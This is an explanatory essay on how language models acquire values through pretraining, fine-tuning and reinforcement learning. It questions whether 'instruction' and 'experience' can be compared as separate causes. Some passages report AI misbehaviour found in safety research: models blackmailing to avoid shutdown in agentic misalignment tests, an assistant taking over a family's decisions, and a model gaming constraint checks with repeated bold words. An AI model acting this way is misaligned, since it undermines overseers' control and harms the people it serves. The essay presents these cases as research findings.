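# Why instruction and experience cannot be cleanly separated in language-model value training

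## How a language model acquires values in training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text produces an answer, an essay or a command to another program. The output depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that developers set through training. During training, the model also acquires something that looks like values. It helps with some requests and declines others fairly consistently, even in situations absent from the training data.

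Suppose a customer asks a shop's sales assistant, which is built on a language model, whether a laptop is new. The shop has refurbished it, and "yes" would probably close the sale, but the assistant says no. Its training text may have included a document stating that assistants of this kind do not mislead customers. It may have learned to reproduce example conversations in which an assistant answered honestly. Or it may have tried both answers during training, and the honest one scored higher. The customer cannot tell which of these happened, but the difference might matter later, when the same assistant negotiates with a supplier's software and no customer is present. People who ask whether values generalise better when a model is told what to value, or when it learns from what happens after it acts, are asking how it will behave in new situations like this one.

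### From web text to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through a huge text corpus, most of it from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its error at a given position, the loss, is

loss = −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the actual token at position t, x_1 to x_{t−1} are the preceding tokens, θ is the set of weights, and p_θ is the probability assigned by a model with those weights. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The training algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then moves on to more text. Nothing in the formula marks text as good or bad, so a sermon and a scam email lead to the same kind of update.

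The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows one completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by scraps about Florida's governor, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Values can already enter at this stage, because the corpus is full of moral rules and stories about how people and machines behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that Anthropic's Claude models fall back on expectations learned from the corpus, including its science fiction about AI, wherever later training leaves a gap. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI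 was called Claude.

Some developers do midtraining next. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages in which the model keeps predicting text, with the same loss as before, but from a more specialised selection mixed with general material. Their experiments cover domains such as code and mathematics, but the technique is also used to teach values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) train models on synthetic documents about the facts, rules or motives that should influence later behaviour. Another language model writes these documents in the style of ordinary articles or reports, working from a short description of the target.

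In commercial practice the description may be a model spec, a written document that states how a developer wants its model to behave and often why. OpenAI publishes one under that name, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the spec's primary audience, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude. Both companies admit that their models depart from the text. One explanation OpenAI gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

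Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the text-continuing model to answer prompts. The data are demonstrations, which pair prompts with responses the model should reproduce, and the loss is again the next-token loss, summed over the tokens of the response. The model can learn the dispositions the responses display along with their format. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model separately on two public datasets and repeatedly asked it about contested topics during training. On immigration, one dataset raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, with most of that shift in the first tenth of training. The other left that probability unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. The first dataset consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which tends to give neutral, refusal-like replies, so the Llama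 model probably learned GPT-3.5's caution from examples that nobody had chosen for their politics.

Demonstrations can include reasons as well as actions. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a tempting opportunity for misconduct, and the model's rate of harmful actions in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons for declining lowered the rate to about 3%.

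In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from preferences, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. In task environments, the score can come from the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. Some environments train conduct directly. Anthropic's harmlessness training once consisted almost entirely of chat. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests in such chats unchanged, but added descriptions of irrelevant tools and made the system prompts (the developer's text above the conversation) more varied and complex. When training included these altered chats, the model improved faster on tests where it acts autonomously.

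A scorer can only pass on differences that its data contain. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on standard preference data barely changed the stances set by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same positions. When they built a dataset in which the two answers deliberately differed in values, the stances changed. The finding that SFT sets a model's values therefore reflects the datasets in common use more than the training methods.

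After training, a developer can still instruct the model through a prompt. If the developer writes "never mislead a customer" above the conversation, the model may well comply, but its weights don't change and the effect lasts only as long as the text is there. Prompts can also conflict, so OpenAI's Model Spec contains a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to determine which the model should follow.

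### The two updates compared

RL looks unlike prediction until one writes down what it does to the weights. Its aim is a high average score. For a prompt x, let R(x, y) be the score of response y; the average is then the sum, over all possible responses, of p_θ(y | x) · R(x, y). To raise it, the algorithm needs its gradient ∇_θ, the list of directions in which to move the weights. The scores do not depend on the weights, only the probabilities do, and calculus gives ∇p = p · ∇log p. Substituting this gives

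∇_θ (average score) = average over sampled y of [ R(x, y) · ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x) ]

This is the policy gradient, which Lambert derives in full. In practice, the algorithm samples some responses, multiplies each one's ∇log p by its score, and takes a small step. To reduce noise, it usually first subtracts a baseline from each score, such as the average score of the other samples. Production systems add other features, such as a limit on the size of each step.

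An SFT step uses exactly the term ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x), because lowering −log p raises log p. The laptop example shows how close the two are. Suppose the model can give only two responses, "No, refurbished" with probability 0.2 and "Yes, brand new" with probability 0.8. A single weight z controls the split, so the honest answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then ∇log p is 0.8 for the honest answer and −0.2 for the false one. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, the updates are as follows.

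| Training event | Multiplier | Change in z | New probability of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer supplies the honest answer (SFT) | 1 | +0.8 | 0.36 |
| Model produces the honest answer, score +1 (RL) | +1 | +0.8 | 0.36 |
| Model produces the false answer, score −1 (RL) | −1 | +0.2 | 0.23 |
| Model produces the false answer and makes the sale, score +1 (RL) | +1 | −0.2 | 0.17 |

The top two rows are the same update. All four events raise or lower the probability of a sequence of tokens, but they differ in who produced the sequence and in the number that multiplies the update. This model gives the honest answer once in five tries, so RL soon has something to reward. If it gave that answer once in a million tries, RL would take a very long time to produce one to reward, whereas a demonstration would work immediately. Plain imitation multiplies every update by 1, so it cannot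 mark a response as bad. Scores can, but they may track the wrong thing, as the last row shows.

Training on a document fits the same scheme. Training on the sentence "our assistants tell customers the truth about stock" raises the probability of that sentence, but the sentence contains neither answer about the laptop. If the honest answer also becomes more likely, it is because the same weights produce both texts. Demonstrations and rewards also depend on this kind of spillover once the assistant moves from the laptop question to dealing with the supplier's software. We cannot determine from the formulas how far the spillover reaches, so someone has to measure it.

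### Measuring a value

A value here is a disposition to favour some outcomes or acts over others across many situations, including ones absent from training. This definition covers only behaviour and leaves open whether the model cares about anything. Researchers measure values in several ways.

The simplest way to measure a model's values is to ask it open-ended questions. Bhatia and colleagues asked a model 550 such questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and sampled five answers to each. Another model, GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers define the model's value on immigration, for example, as the average of each of these three probabilities over the immigration questions. This method measures only the model's stated views, so it doesn't show how the model would act.

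Testing a model on choices held out from training comes closer to measuring its conduct. In a setting that Baines and colleagues call Dispatch, the model sends trading ships on their routes and can choose each ship by cost or by the rules of a fictional charter. Both motives lead to the same ship in the main training examples but to different ships in the test, so the model's choice there shows which motive it took from training. Everything in the setting is invented, which keeps associations from pretraining out of the result but also makes the setting somewhat unlike real work.

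Researchers try to close that distance with simulated workplace scenarios. The best known is the agentic misalignment evaluation, which Anthropic published in 2025. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the model runs as a company's email agent, learns from context that it may be replaced, and has an opportunity to prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking proprietary data. In the blackmail version, the emails show that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Researchers run the scenario many times, and the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful action is its misalignment rate. Kutasov and colleagues print a transcript in which the model notes that its plan could count as blackmail but goes ahead because being switched off would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal.

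These scenarios have weaknesses. Kutasov and colleagues think the model may read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and play the AI villain such a story calls for, so the test would partly measure the model's expectations about fiction. A developer can also train the model on near-copies of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero that way, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike that training. A low rate is therefore stronger evidence when the test is out-of-distribution, meaning fundamentally unlike anything in the training data.

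A model's stated values do not always match its choices. NYU Shanghai's *When AI Says One Thing but Does Another* describes a household assistant that disavows dominance when asked, then makes a family's healthcare decisions for them and ensures that everyone complies. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, warn against predicting behaviour from stated values alone. In the Dispatch experiments, a model midtrained on the charter followed it in 90% of test cases. When 2% of the later fine-tuning examples favoured profit instead, that figure fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. This can happen because a sentence about the charter and a choice of ship are different token sequences, and training can change the probability of one without changing that of the other.

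The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends partly on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the choices they made in 3,000 dilemmas. When a model had to pick a side every time, the two could look nearly unrelated. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation was about 0.2, where 1 means identical order. Letting it answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions raised this to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well pushed the correlation to zero or below for many models, because they then seldom chose a side. Putting a model's own stated ranking in its prompt did not reliably bring its choices into line with that ranking, and often made the match worse.

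### The contrast between telling and experience

The debate usually contrasts instruction with experience. Instruction here means text that describes in general terms what to do or prefer, and experience means the model's own actions followed by feedback that changes its weights. Anthropic favors explaining rules to a model, arguing that it will handle new cases better if it understands the reasons for them. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have called for systems that learn mainly from their own experience. The results so far don't clearly favor either approach. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on documents about the constitution improved Claude's conduct and that the gain survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of its midtraining documents tended to disappear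 after the model was trained for reasoning. The models, documents and tests all differed, so it is hard to say why the results disagree.

A more basic difficulty is that instruction and experience may not be separate causes that can be compared. Claude uses Anthropic's constitution to write training documents, write model conversations and rank candidate responses. An assistant that tells the truth about a laptop could have learned honesty from all three, each drawing on the same page of the constitution. If some version of the question "told or learned from experience?" is well posed, an experimenter would still have to work out what to hold fixed and what to vary to answer it.

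## What "instruction" and "experience" can mean for a language model

Researchers who study how models learn do not agree on what counts as experience. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for reinforcement learning and treats demonstrations and instructions as separate ways to learn. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a record of the model's earlier attempts, which the model reads in its prompt, and groups demonstrations with teaching by an instructor. The literature on machine ethics uses the word more loosely. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives both labelled samples and trial and error as examples of learning through experience, and *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) also includes watching how people behave. A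 sample answer that tells a customer the truth about a laptop could therefore be instruction, experience or neither, depending on the definition.

We can remove that ambiguity by using "instruction" only for general statements and "experience" only for feedback on the model's own actions, but a harder problem remains. Typical cases of the two still differ in five ways: where the information is, how general it is, whether it tells the model what to do or describes something, what form the learning signal takes, and who produced the behaviour.

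### Five distinctions

Location is the easiest to define. Information sits in the prompt if its effect disappears when someone deletes it from the prompt, and in the weights if the effect carries over to a fresh conversation. The sentence "never mislead a customer" can be in either place. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare the two places by asking how much the same data D helps a model with a question it has not seen:

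gain = log₂ [ p(Q | D) / p₀(Q) ]

Here Q is the correct answer, p₀(Q) is the probability the model gave it without the data, and p(Q | D) is the probability once D is in the prompt or the weights. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the gain is one bit. They prove that, whether D is in the prompt or the weights, the average gain equals the information the model stores about the answer, plus a correction to its general expectations (about the format of answers, for example), minus what it loses by using the stored information poorly. The comparison is well posed because D is the same in both cases, although it measures prediction and not conduct.

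The same text can have very different effects depending on whether a model reads it in a prompt or is trained on it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sentences that named a fictional celebrity and then described that person, and tested whether it could pick the name given the description. It was nearly always right when the sentences were in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on them. The prompt's advantage was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers added reversals and other consequences of the training sentences, written out by a model, to the data. It then did better than the prompt in many of the tests. The study used invented facts, not values,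 but it shows that a developer who moves a text from the prompt into training can't assume it will have the same effect.

Context and weights are less distinct at the level of mechanism. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that running a transformer block (the repeated unit in most language models) with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights. That implied change lasts only as long as the context does, so the deletion test still distinguishes the two.

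Information differs in generality. It can state a rule, which applies to a whole class of cases without listing them, or it can report or show a particular case. "Our assistants tell customers the truth about stock" is a rule, and "the assistant told Mr Lee that his laptop was refurbished" is a particular case. Both sentences could appear in the same prompt or training document. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts in which copying a nearby example gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the answer consistent with the rule.

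Cook and colleagues studied the same difference in the weights. They trained models on invented Python functions, each with a name, and wrote separate losses for the rule and for the behaviour it defines:

loss on the rule = −log p(code | name)

loss on the behaviour = −log p(output | name, input)

Training on a function's code and training on worked examples of it both use an ordinary next-token loss. Reducing the loss on the code did not by itself teach a model to run the function. The models also needed training on a set of functions for which they saw code and worked examples together, either before or after they saw the code of the test functions. With that additional training, seeing one function's code taught Qwen3-14B about as much as 100 worked examples of it, although models still ran functions more reliably with the code in the prompt. A rule and its applications are therefore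 different training data, even when every application follows from the rule. Running a function is very different from telling a customer the truth, so the figure of 100 may not apply to values.

A text can also direct or describe. "Tell customers the truth about stock" directs, and "our assistants tell customers the truth about stock" describes, but the two are equally general. Philosophers care about this difference because what people do doesn't establish what they should do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) warns that inferring what is right from observation alone commits the naturalistic fallacy. But training a model doesn't require a valid inference. Either sentence changes the weights and could make an honest answer more likely. Cook and colleagues group instructions, rules and descriptions together as declarative text, so their work doesn't show which form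 has more effect. Demonstrations neither direct nor describe, because the honest answer to the customer is an example of the conduct, not a statement about it.

The learning signal is a text if the training data specify which tokens the model should produce. It is a score if training attaches a number to tokens that already exist. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a score carries much less information than a text, because a long answer may receive a single number. On-policy distillation provides more detailed scores. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model's probabilities supply a score for every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes this as scoring each step of a maths solution, so that the student learns which steps went wrong. The student gets feedback on its own answer, as in reinforcement learning, but the feedback is nearly as detailed as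 an example answer.

Authorship means who produced the behaviour the model learns from, or who wrote the text if it contains no behaviour. Data are on-policy if the model being trained has just produced them. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one reason this matters: a student model that trains only on a teacher's fixed answers has exposure bias, meaning that it never practises continuing from its own words, including its mistakes. Authorship is usually correlated with the form of the signal, since developers tend to score a model's own answers and have it imitate someone else's. But a developer can also train an assistant on demonstrations selected from its own best answers, or on people's rankings of answers that other models wrote.

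### Six cases

The table applies the five distinctions to six ways of influencing an assistant. It assumes that the story is part of the training text, that the demonstration comes from someone else, and that the model reads its own lesson in the prompt on its next attempt.

| Case | Location | Generality | Directs or describes | Learning signal | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in a system prompt | Prompt | General | Directs | None, since the weights stay fixed | Someone else |
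| Midtraining documents that discuss a model spec | Weights | Mostly general | Mostly describes | Text | Someone else |
| Short story about an honest AI | Weights | Particular | Describes | Text | Someone else |
| Demonstration | Weights | Particular | Neither | Text | Someone else |
| RL with a grader that reads a written rule | Weights | Particular answers, general rule | Neither for the model; the rule directs the grader | Score | The model |
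| Lesson the model wrote after its own failed attempt | Prompt | Usually general | Usually directs | None while it stays in the prompt | The model |

The everyday words "instruction" and "experience" fit only the system prompt well, because a rule there is an instruction by any definition. The midtraining documents also count as instruction, but they aren't in the model's context when it answers a customer. The model learned to predict them earlier, as it would learn to predict a story.

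The story is neither instruction nor experience, and is better called narrated experience. It describes an action and its result, as an account of an experience would, but the one who acts is a character rather than the model. Whether a model learns from it as it would from a rule or from acting should be left open. The demonstration also fits neither word, because it contains no general statement and the model imitates it without taking any action that could receive feedback.

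Reinforcement learning with a grader that applies a written rule counts as experience, because the model acts, receives a score and changes. But what it learns depends on the rule. If the developer changes "reward honesty about stock" to "reward sales", the same model with the same prompts will learn different conduct. A lesson the model writes for itself also mixes instruction and experience. Suppose an assistant misstates a laptop's condition, loses the sale, and writes "check the stock record before answering". That sentence is an instruction that came from experience, but writing it changes no weights. If a developer later trained the model on the same sentence, the lesson would move into the weights.

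Some of these cases are much closer than the words "instruction" and "experience" suggest. The documents about the spec and the story differ mainly in generality, and the rule in the system prompt and the self-written lesson differ mainly in who wrote them. An experimenter could learn something fairly definite from comparing either pair. People usually have in mind a rule in a prompt and reinforcement learning on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, which differ on all five distinctions.

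### The argument from confounding

These differences support an argument that the question "instruction or experience?" is badly posed as it stands.

1. A contrast between two kinds of training is well posed only if they differ in one respect, or in several respects that always go together.
2. Instruction and experience, as people use the words, differ in location, generality, directing or describing, signal and authorship.
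3. These respects do not always go together, as the cases in the table demonstrate.
4. So the question has no single answer until someone says which respect it is about.

The trouble the argument points to is confounding: two conditions differ in several ways at once, so the result could come from any of them. Suppose an assistant deals honestly with a supplier's software in 80 of 100 runs when its prompt contains a rule, and in 60 of 100 runs after reinforcement learning without one. If the five effects simply add up, then

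20 = d_location + d_generality + d_directing + d_signal + d_authorship

This is one equation with five unknowns. If the developer moves the rule into training documents, the advantage will disappear if it comes entirely from location but remain if it comes entirely from generality. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Adding the five effects may also be wrong, because the effect of one respect could depend on another.

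Work by Hu and colleagues shows how easily a comparison between two kinds of learning can become a comparison between training and prompting. To study learning from an instructor, they trained models on another model's maths solutions. Models did better on all eight maths benchmarks when they could also ask the instructor a question about each problem. To study learning from concepts, they left the weights unchanged and put descriptions of game rules and strategy in the prompt. The descriptions made a model with 1.5 billion weights worse at all six games, but helped models with 14 and 32 billion weights at most of them. Hu and colleagues do not conclude that instructors teach better than concepts, which would require comparing trained models with prompted ones.

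The first premise is too strict if it rules out every comparison of packages, but the argument holds for general claims about instruction and experience. A hospital can usefully compare an operation with a drug even though they differ in many ways, and a developer can likewise compare one exact prompt with one exact reinforcement-learning run and deploy whichever works better. The result extends to other kinds of instruction and experience only if they share whatever made the difference, which the comparison doesn't identify. Even versions of the same supposed kind can differ, as Anthropic and OpenAI report different results on whether the effects of training documents last. One successful method therefore isn't enough to support a conclusion about instruction in general.

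### Day, night and machine ethics

A defender of the contrast between instruction and experience can reply that it still has clear cases, even if the border between them is blurred. On this view, a rule in a prompt is plainly instruction, learning from whether a program passes its tests is plainly experience, and a lesson the model writes for itself is a borderline case.

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, has sorted its methods in much this way for two decades. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divided them into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. A top-down approach translates existing moral knowledge into a program that follows set guidelines, whereas a bottom-up approach lets the machine learn how to act, for instance from labelled data or by reinforcement learning (Tolmeijer, 2020, *Implementations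 in Machine Ethics*). Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, found weaknesses in both. Moral principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all. They think a developmental route, modelled on how children acquire morality, may be the most practicable, but the process is unreliable even in people. A hybrid approach combines the two where neither meets every requirement alone. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses these three categories.

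Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, place methods for teaching AI values on a continuum from top-down to bottom-up. They put model specs that a developer applies directly in the prompt at the top-down end. They put learning from human preferences at the bottom-up end, along with training on fables or religious texts. Constitutional AI is in the middle. It is Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback from models that are given written principles.

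The split suited the programs it was first meant for, since a top-down program executed its rule as code, while a purely bottom-up learner had no rule to execute. In a language model, even a rule in the prompt works only through trained weights. The midtraining documents therefore have no obvious place on the continuum. People wrote the principles, which makes the method top-down, but the model learns them by predicting text, as it would learn from fables. Calling the method a hybrid doesn't help much, because reinforcement learning with a rule-reading grader and the self-written lesson would also be hybrids, although the three cases differ in location, signal and authorship.

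The words "day" and "night" are meaningful even though dusk exists, and mixed cases don't make "instruction" and "experience" meaningless either. But the argument from confounding is about the clear cases. Suppose a country has more fatal crashes per mile driven at night than by day. Darkness, tiredness and alcohol could each be responsible, wherever we draw the line between day and night, and better street lighting would help only with darkness. Similarly, a rule in a prompt is clearly instruction and reinforcement learning on test results is clearly experience, but they differ in several ways at once, so a comparison between them can't show which difference caused the result.

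Day and night also differ in the height of the sun, which determines which is which and explains many of their other differences. Instruction and experience lack an obvious equivalent. A defender of the contrast could look for one, and the best candidate may be whether an action is judged by someone's statement of what is right or by its consequences. But by that standard, reinforcement learning with a grader that applies written rules counts as instruction, even though the model acts, gets a score and has its weights updated. The defender would have replaced the original contrast with a sixth distinction, perhaps a useful one.

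### Three positions

One could keep the contrast between instruction and experience because developers have to decide whether to spend their effort on documents or on training environments, and the two words describe that choice well enough. Even if the two aren't cleanly separate causes, the contrast is useful if most reasonable ways of telling a model what to value beat most reasonable ways of letting it learn from feedback, or the reverse, across different models and tests. If the winner changes whenever someone rewrites the documents or picks another grader, the contrast gives developers little guidance.

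Researchers could also replace the contrast between instruction and experience with the separate distinctions it combines. They would ask whether a given rule has more effect in the prompt or in the weights, or whether a model learns more from its own answers than from someone else's. Lampinen and colleagues have shown that location (prompt or weights) can be studied this way for facts. The approach is only worth the extra work if each distinction has an effect in more than one setting.

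The last option is to drop the contrast without replacing it. This would be reasonable if the distinctions depended on one another so strongly that none had a stable effect of its own. For example, a score might help when the model has read the reasons for a rule and harm when it hasn't, and the pattern might reverse in a larger model. Researchers could then compare only complete training recipes, each on a particular model, and would have to repeat the comparison whenever the recipe or the model changed.

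## Following instructions is itself learned

A developer who writes "never mislead a customer" above a conversation expects the model to follow that instruction, but base models often don't follow instructions. In 2022, OpenAI published an example in which its base model GPT-3 received a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests, including one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because such requests often appear in lists of exercises. A present-day assistant would give an explanation. Since the prompt is the same in both cases, the difference must come from the weights.

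This suggests an argument against treating instruction as a separate cause of a model's conduct:

1. An instruction changes behaviour only in a reader who is disposed to act on it.
2. That disposition cannot come from instructions alone, because the reader would already have to be disposed to act on those.
3. So every effect of an instruction rests on earlier learning of another kind.

If this is right, part of the credit for anything an instruction achieves belongs to whatever taught the model to follow instructions.

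### Achilles, the Tortoise and the prompt

The claim that instructions can't create the disposition to follow them resembles a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts that (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept also that (C) if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still asks why he should accept Z. Achilles then needs another statement, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. Philosophers usually conclude that drawing an inference is something a reasoner does, and that adding premises can't replace it.

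Carroll's regress concerns beliefs, but it also arises for instructions. Suppose a model doesn't follow the instruction "never mislead a customer", and the developer adds "follow all instructions in this prompt". The added sentence is also an instruction, so a model that doesn't follow instructions won't follow it either. As long as the weights stay fixed, adding more instructions can't change the behavior of a model that isn't disposed to follow any of them.

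Training raises the probability of every sentence in the data, even those the model would have ignored in a prompt. Training on a book of rules will therefore change the model, and it is logically possible for the change to include a habit of following rules. The claim that instructions alone can't produce this habit is close to a logical truth for prompts, but only an empirical claim for training data.

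The claim that an instruction works only on a reader disposed to act on it is plausible only if "works" means changing the output in the direction the instruction asks for. The moon-landing request did change GPT-3's output, since the model probably wouldn't have written about gravity and six-year-olds without it. Even changes in the requested direction can be hard to identify. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a small model on hundreds of language tasks, each with a written definition. For some versions of the model, they cut each definition down to the list of permitted answers, or removed it if the task had no such list. These versions did almost as well on new tasks as versions trained on the full definitions. With very little training data, the model scored about 43% on classification tasks, while guessing at random among the permitted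 answers scored 42.6%. Most of the apparent gain in instruction following could therefore have come from learning which answers were allowed.

That model had 770 million weights, and larger ones make more use of the wording. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a seven-billion-weight model trained on instructions paired with responses. Its score on open-ended tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they removed the definitions.

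The "learning of another kind" in this conclusion could come from reward, but it could also come from imitating demonstrations or predicting text in which people do as they are told. Although instruction depends on this learning, a developer can still compare different rules while keeping a model's disposition to follow instructions constant. The results will then hold for models with that disposition, and perhaps not for others.

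### Skinner and Galizio

Psychologists had a version of this argument long before language models. In 1966 B. F. Skinner introduced the term rule-governed behaviour for what people do under the control of rules and instructions, as opposed to contingency-shaped behaviour, which consequences control directly. *Development and initial validation of the Generalized Tracking Questionnaire* gives the example of a rat that learns to wait a minute before pressing a lever because it gets food only if a minute has passed since the last portion. A person could do the same at once after reading a notice. Rules are especially useful where learning from consequences would be dangerous. *The Polish adaptation of the measurements of rule-governed behaviors* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a street. Rules also help where the consequences are remote. *Follow, Flex, and Flout* discusses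 giving up smoking, whose benefits are too delayed and uncertain to compete with the immediate pleasure of a cigarette.

Skinner argued in 1966, and again in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), that people follow a rule because following rules has had good results for them before. On this view, instruction works only because of earlier experience, so experience is more basic than instruction.

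Mark Galizio tested the idea in experiments he published in 1979. Participants lost small sums of money unless they turned a handle often enough, and labels indicated how often they had to turn it. They adjusted quickly to accurate labels. They kept following inaccurate labels that only made them work more than necessary, but stopped once following a label lost them money. The loss had weakened a disposition to follow instructions that they must have acquired before the experiment.

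Later work supports Skinner's view, but also suggests that rewards control rule-following only loosely. In *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, Ruiz Méndez (2024) gave eight students two rules that were rewarded at different rates, then put them in a situation where the rules conflicted. The students favoured the rule that had been rewarded more often. However, people also keep following rules that are no longer accurate, a common pattern covered in the systematic review *The rule-based insensitivity effect*. Galizio's results suggest this happens partly because someone who always obeys a rule may never find out that it is wrong.

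The analogy with language models fails in at least two ways. Galizio's participants changed their behaviour during the experiment, but a deployed model's weights stay fixed. If a shop's instructions lose it sales all day, its AI assistant will follow them just as readily in a new conversation the next morning, unless the developer retrains it. Money also mattered to the participants, whereas an RL score changes a model's behaviour whether or not the model wants anything.

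The most important difference is the source of the disposition to follow instructions. Skinner's explanation requires that people have experienced consequences for following rules. A model in pretraining only predicts text, some of which describes or contains other people's responses to instructions. It follows no rules and receives no rewards. If a model can acquire the disposition by predicting text, Skinner's account is at best incomplete for models.

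### Rewarding obedience

The history of AI assistants supports Skinner only in part, because GPT-3 learned to follow instructions from demonstrations as well as from reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's direct forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that contractors had written, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of the model's answers, and then used RL to raise the reward. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The InstructGPT models also followed some instructions in languages that were rare in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone improved on GPT-3, and RL added to that improvement.

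A contractor's preference also reflects qualities of an answer other than obedience. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewarded obedience more directly. They gave a model with eight billion weights ordinary requests with up to six added constraints that a short program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences or a required word, and rewarded it for each constraint it met. Training raised its score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, a benchmark with 25 types of constraint that the model had practised, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, which has 58 types that it had not.

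Practice with some kinds of instruction therefore helps with others, but a model can be very good at the practised kinds and still fail most of the time on new ones. Models trained only on numerical limits outside the tested range, for example on 20 to 40 sentences when the test allowed fewer than 20, also did worse than models trained on the tested range.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained on fixed examples, using the same checking programs to sort other models' answers into pairs of good and bad ones. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one without generating new answers from the model being trained. RL scored much higher than DPO on the practised constraints, 89.7 against 79.7, but only slightly higher on the unfamiliar ones, 30.6 against 29.3. These runs are therefore little evidence that instruction following generalises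 better when a model learns it from its own attempts.

Reward can also change how a model responds when parts of an instruction conflict. In one example, a user asks what price would maximize a flower shop's profit, and adds requirements for length, keywords and highlighting. The trained model just repeats the required words in bold, over and over, without attempting the problem. Another model, which judged answers without seeing the constraints, also scored the model lower after training than before.

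Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the problem by combining the score for constraints, V, with a general reward model's score for quality, S:

reward = V + 1 if V > 0 and S is above a threshold
reward = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S is at or below it
reward = V if V ≤ 0

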